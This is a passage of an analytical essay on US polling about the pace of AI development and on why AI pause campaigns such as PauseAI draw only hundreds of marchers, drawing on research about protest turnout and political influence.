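Polls avoid some of these problems because the pollster chooses whom to ask. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports on a survey of 2,140 US adults by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, conducted between 24 and 28 September 2026. Respondents came from a panel that NORC had recruited by random sampling, and the margin of error was 2.9 percentage points. Asked about the pace of AI development in the United States, 64% said it was too fast. The share was 76% among Democrats and 54%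 among Republicans. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) adds that 27% of respondents chose "about right" and 8% chose "too slow".

Someone who answers "too fast" might want a treaty to halt frontier training, or might just want companies to test their products for longer. Respondents agreed most on broad aims. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. About half said the same of promoting technological innovation, so some people must want both control and innovation.

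Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans were either "very" or "somewhat" concerned that AI might threaten human survival, though those who were "somewhat" concerned may rarely think about it. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, said people were much more worried about humans using AI to harm others, a worry closer to Pull the Plug's complaints than to PauseAI's. The poll also found that 86% favoured independent safety standards for AI companies, a much milder demand than a pause.

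Two weeks earlier, Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) had reported a lower figure on much the same subject. Pollsters word their questions and answer options differently, so the ten-point gap does not establish that fear rose in that fortnight. Measuring a trend requires asking the same question twice, as YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* does for 2023 and September 2026. Concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals and barely moved among conservatives, from 45% to 44%. The growth in worry that the pause groups hope to draw on has therefore been mostly among liberals.

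The most useful finding on support for a pause is probably the headline of CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), which reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. PauseAI's proposal would stop the training of frontier models, at least until developers meet the conditions for resuming. Neither the 64% nor the 73% can therefore be read as support for that proposal, and still less for Stop AI's permanent ban.

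Campaigners sometimes overstate these results. In *Feel powerless about AI risk?*, Wiblin (2026) writes that large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia think AI is advancing "dangerously fast". He links this to the Associated Press story on the AP-NORC poll. The pollsters surveyed only Americans and asked whether AI development was too fast, not whether it was dangerous. Other surveys may support the rest of his claim.

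### Why majorities produce marches of hundreds

If 64% of American adults think AI is developing too fast, that is about 170 million people. The highest estimate of turnout at the October walkout is 3,000, or about one in 57,000 of them.

| What people did | How many | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Gave PauseAI UK over three hours a month | About 20 | Its director's estimate |
| Came reliably to PauseAI UK's events | Perhaps 100 | Its director's estimate |
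| Marched in London on 21 November 2026 | 200 to 1,000 | News reports, no method given |
| Signed PauseAI's petition before the India summit | 1,000 | PauseAI |
| Signed up to the pause campaign in September 2026 | "Tens of thousands" | Foot, no source given |
| Signed the call for a moratorium on superintelligence | 50,000 | Center for AI Safety |
| Said AI was developing too fast | About 170 million Americans | AP-NORC's random sample |

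Only the last number has a known margin of error, and it measures the act that takes the least effort.

Wiblin explains the gap by saying that AI isn't yet extremely important to the people who worry about it, which political scientists call low salience. Someone may sincerely want slower development and still care more about rent or health care. Polls get lower numbers when they ask how strongly people feel than when they ask whether people are concerned. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats, 45% of Independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, though that answer doesn't show where AI ranks among their other worries.

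Low salience is only part of the explanation, because big majorities produce small crowds on other issues too. In *Potentials, Networks, Motivations, and Barriers*, Klandermans and Oegema (1987) tracked how sympathy turned into attendance in a Dutch town before a huge demonstration against nuclear missiles in 1983. About three-quarters of residents sympathised with the cause. The campaign reached about three-quarters of those sympathisers, for example through a leaflet or a friend. Of the people it reached, about one in six intended to go, and about one in three of those actually went. Although the movement was well organised, only a few per cent of the town took part.

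Over the last two steps, about one in 18 of the sympathisers the campaign reached went to the demonstration. At that rate, a campaign must reach about 18,000 sympathisers to get 1,000 marchers. That is close to the low end of the "tens of thousands" of people said to have joined the pause campaign two months before its largest march. The match may be a coincidence, and the Dutch rates are probably too high for a young movement. But it suggests that pause groups draw only hundreds of people partly because they can invite only a few tens of thousands, even if millions agree with them.

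The time, money and effort needed to attend a march matter most at the last step, when people decide whether to turn up. A marcher gives up half a day, often pays for a train, and may have to find childcare. PauseAI UK says that a large fraction of its members had never done grassroots campaigning before. It considers this a strength because such people seem more like the general public, but they are also less likely to have friends who are going to the march.

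Others doubt that marching would help. One more person makes no visible difference to a crowd, and 39% of Americans said in an AP-NORC poll that neither party could be trusted to handle AI well. That distrust might lead some of them to protest and others to conclude that there is nobody worth petitioning. Wiblin wrote his article for people who fear a catastrophe and feel powerless to prevent it.

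Gates (2026), who founded a grassroots group, emphasises money instead in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*. Gates argues that the campaigns are badly underfunded and that too few people are acting. The Dutch study gives some support to the idea that more organisers would produce bigger crowds, since someone has to invite people. However, most of the groups in Gates's roundup described their own work, and nobody had independently verified their claims.

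### Does the size of a protest matter?

Politicians seem to respond to the size of a protest. In *Demonstrating Power* (2017), Wouters and Walgrave showed fictional television news reports of a demonstration to Belgian politicians, varying the number of protesters and how worthy, united and committed they appeared. Numbers and unity had the strongest effects on how important the politicians considered the issue, what position they took and what they said they would do. Because the demonstration was fictional, the size they responded to was the one reported in the news. Until someone checks it, an exaggerated figure might therefore influence politicians as much as an accurate one.

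The experiment's result for unity suggests a drawback to coalition marches, which can draw more people but make the message less unified. Pull the Plug may have doubled PauseAI's crowd in February 2026, but the speakers that day covered topics ranging from electricity to autonomous weapons. A politician watching the news might have been more impressed by 300 people but less sure what they wanted. The experiment doesn't show which effect would be larger in that case.

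*Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam and colleagues, 2013) used rainfall to study the effects of real protests. The Tea Party, a conservative American movement, held rallies in hundreds of places on 15 April 2009, and rain reduced turnout at some of them. Once the researchers had allowed for each place's usual rainfall, rain that day was unrelated to local politics, so it worked almost like a random experiment on turnout. Places with good weather that day later had a stronger Tea Party movement and more Republican votes in the 2010 elections. Each extra protester was associated with more than one extra vote, and members of Congress from districts with larger rallies voted more conservatively.

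This is the most encouraging of these studies for AI campaigners, because many Tea Party rallies were local events rather than enormous marches. But they took place across the country on the same day, and the movement had sympathetic national television coverage and a party to vote for. Irreplaceable's walkout copied the same-day national format, but its crowds were much smaller wherever anyone reported a size.

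Activists often cite a rule from the political scientist Erica Chenoweth, a co-founder of the Crowd Counting Consortium. In a dataset of campaigns since 1900, every campaign with peak participation of at least 3.5% of the population had succeeded. In Britain that is about 2.4 million people, and in the United States about 12 million. The rule comes from campaigns to overthrow a government or win independence, not from campaigns for a new law or treaty. Chenoweth has since identified two exceptions, in Brunei in 1962 and in Bahrain in the early 2010s, and has warned against treating the figure as a target. Most of the successful campaigns never reached 3.5%. Those that did had probably already won over much of the country, so their turnout may have been more a result of their strength than a cause of it.

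PauseAI UK hopes to bring a million people to Westminster after an AI catastrophe, which would be about 1.4% of the UK population. Police estimated that at least 750,000 people marched in London against the invasion of Iraq in February 2003, and Britain joined the invasion the next month.

A commenter on the chapter's review gave its scenario a 0.5% chance, multiplying a 50% chance that protests keep doubling, a 10% chance of a large enough catastrophe and a 10% chance that the government acts. Miller replied that the last two are not independent, because a government is much more likely to act after a catastrophe, and he put the chance of the catastrophe at 30%. If the government then had a 50% chance of acting, the combined chance would be 7.5%. Miller's objection is right, but it weakens the case for the march, because a government frightened by a catastrophe might act whether or not a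 million people came.

There is very little evidence about AI protests themselves. Pi and colleagues did not record crowd sizes in their 43 cases, so their study cannot show whether bigger protests achieved more. No well-known experiment has tested how the public or politicians respond to a march about AI. PauseAI argues in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement* that a movement would make good governance of AI more likely, but the article is an appeal for funding.

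The groups' own examples of success are hard to interpret. PauseAI says its volunteers were among those who contacted senators in 2025 about a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1, a margin too large for any single group to have been decisive. PauseAI UK has a more specific example. It protested outside Google DeepMind in June 2025, and in August it published a letter from over 60 politicians complaining that the company had broken its safety commitments. Google had not given Britain's AI Security Institute access to Gemini 2.5 Pro before release, but it did so for Gemini 3 Pro a couple of months after the letter. The timing suggests the campaign may have helped, although Google might have done this anyway. If it did help, the politicians' signatures and the coverage in Time magazine probably mattered more than the size of the protest, which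 drew about 75 people.

A crowd of 200 to 1,000 is too small to show a government that it will lose an election, but it can attract reporters, recruit volunteers and give a sympathetic MP a reason to raise the subject. For those purposes, growing from 300 people to 600 may matter less than having one clear demand and a target able to grant it.
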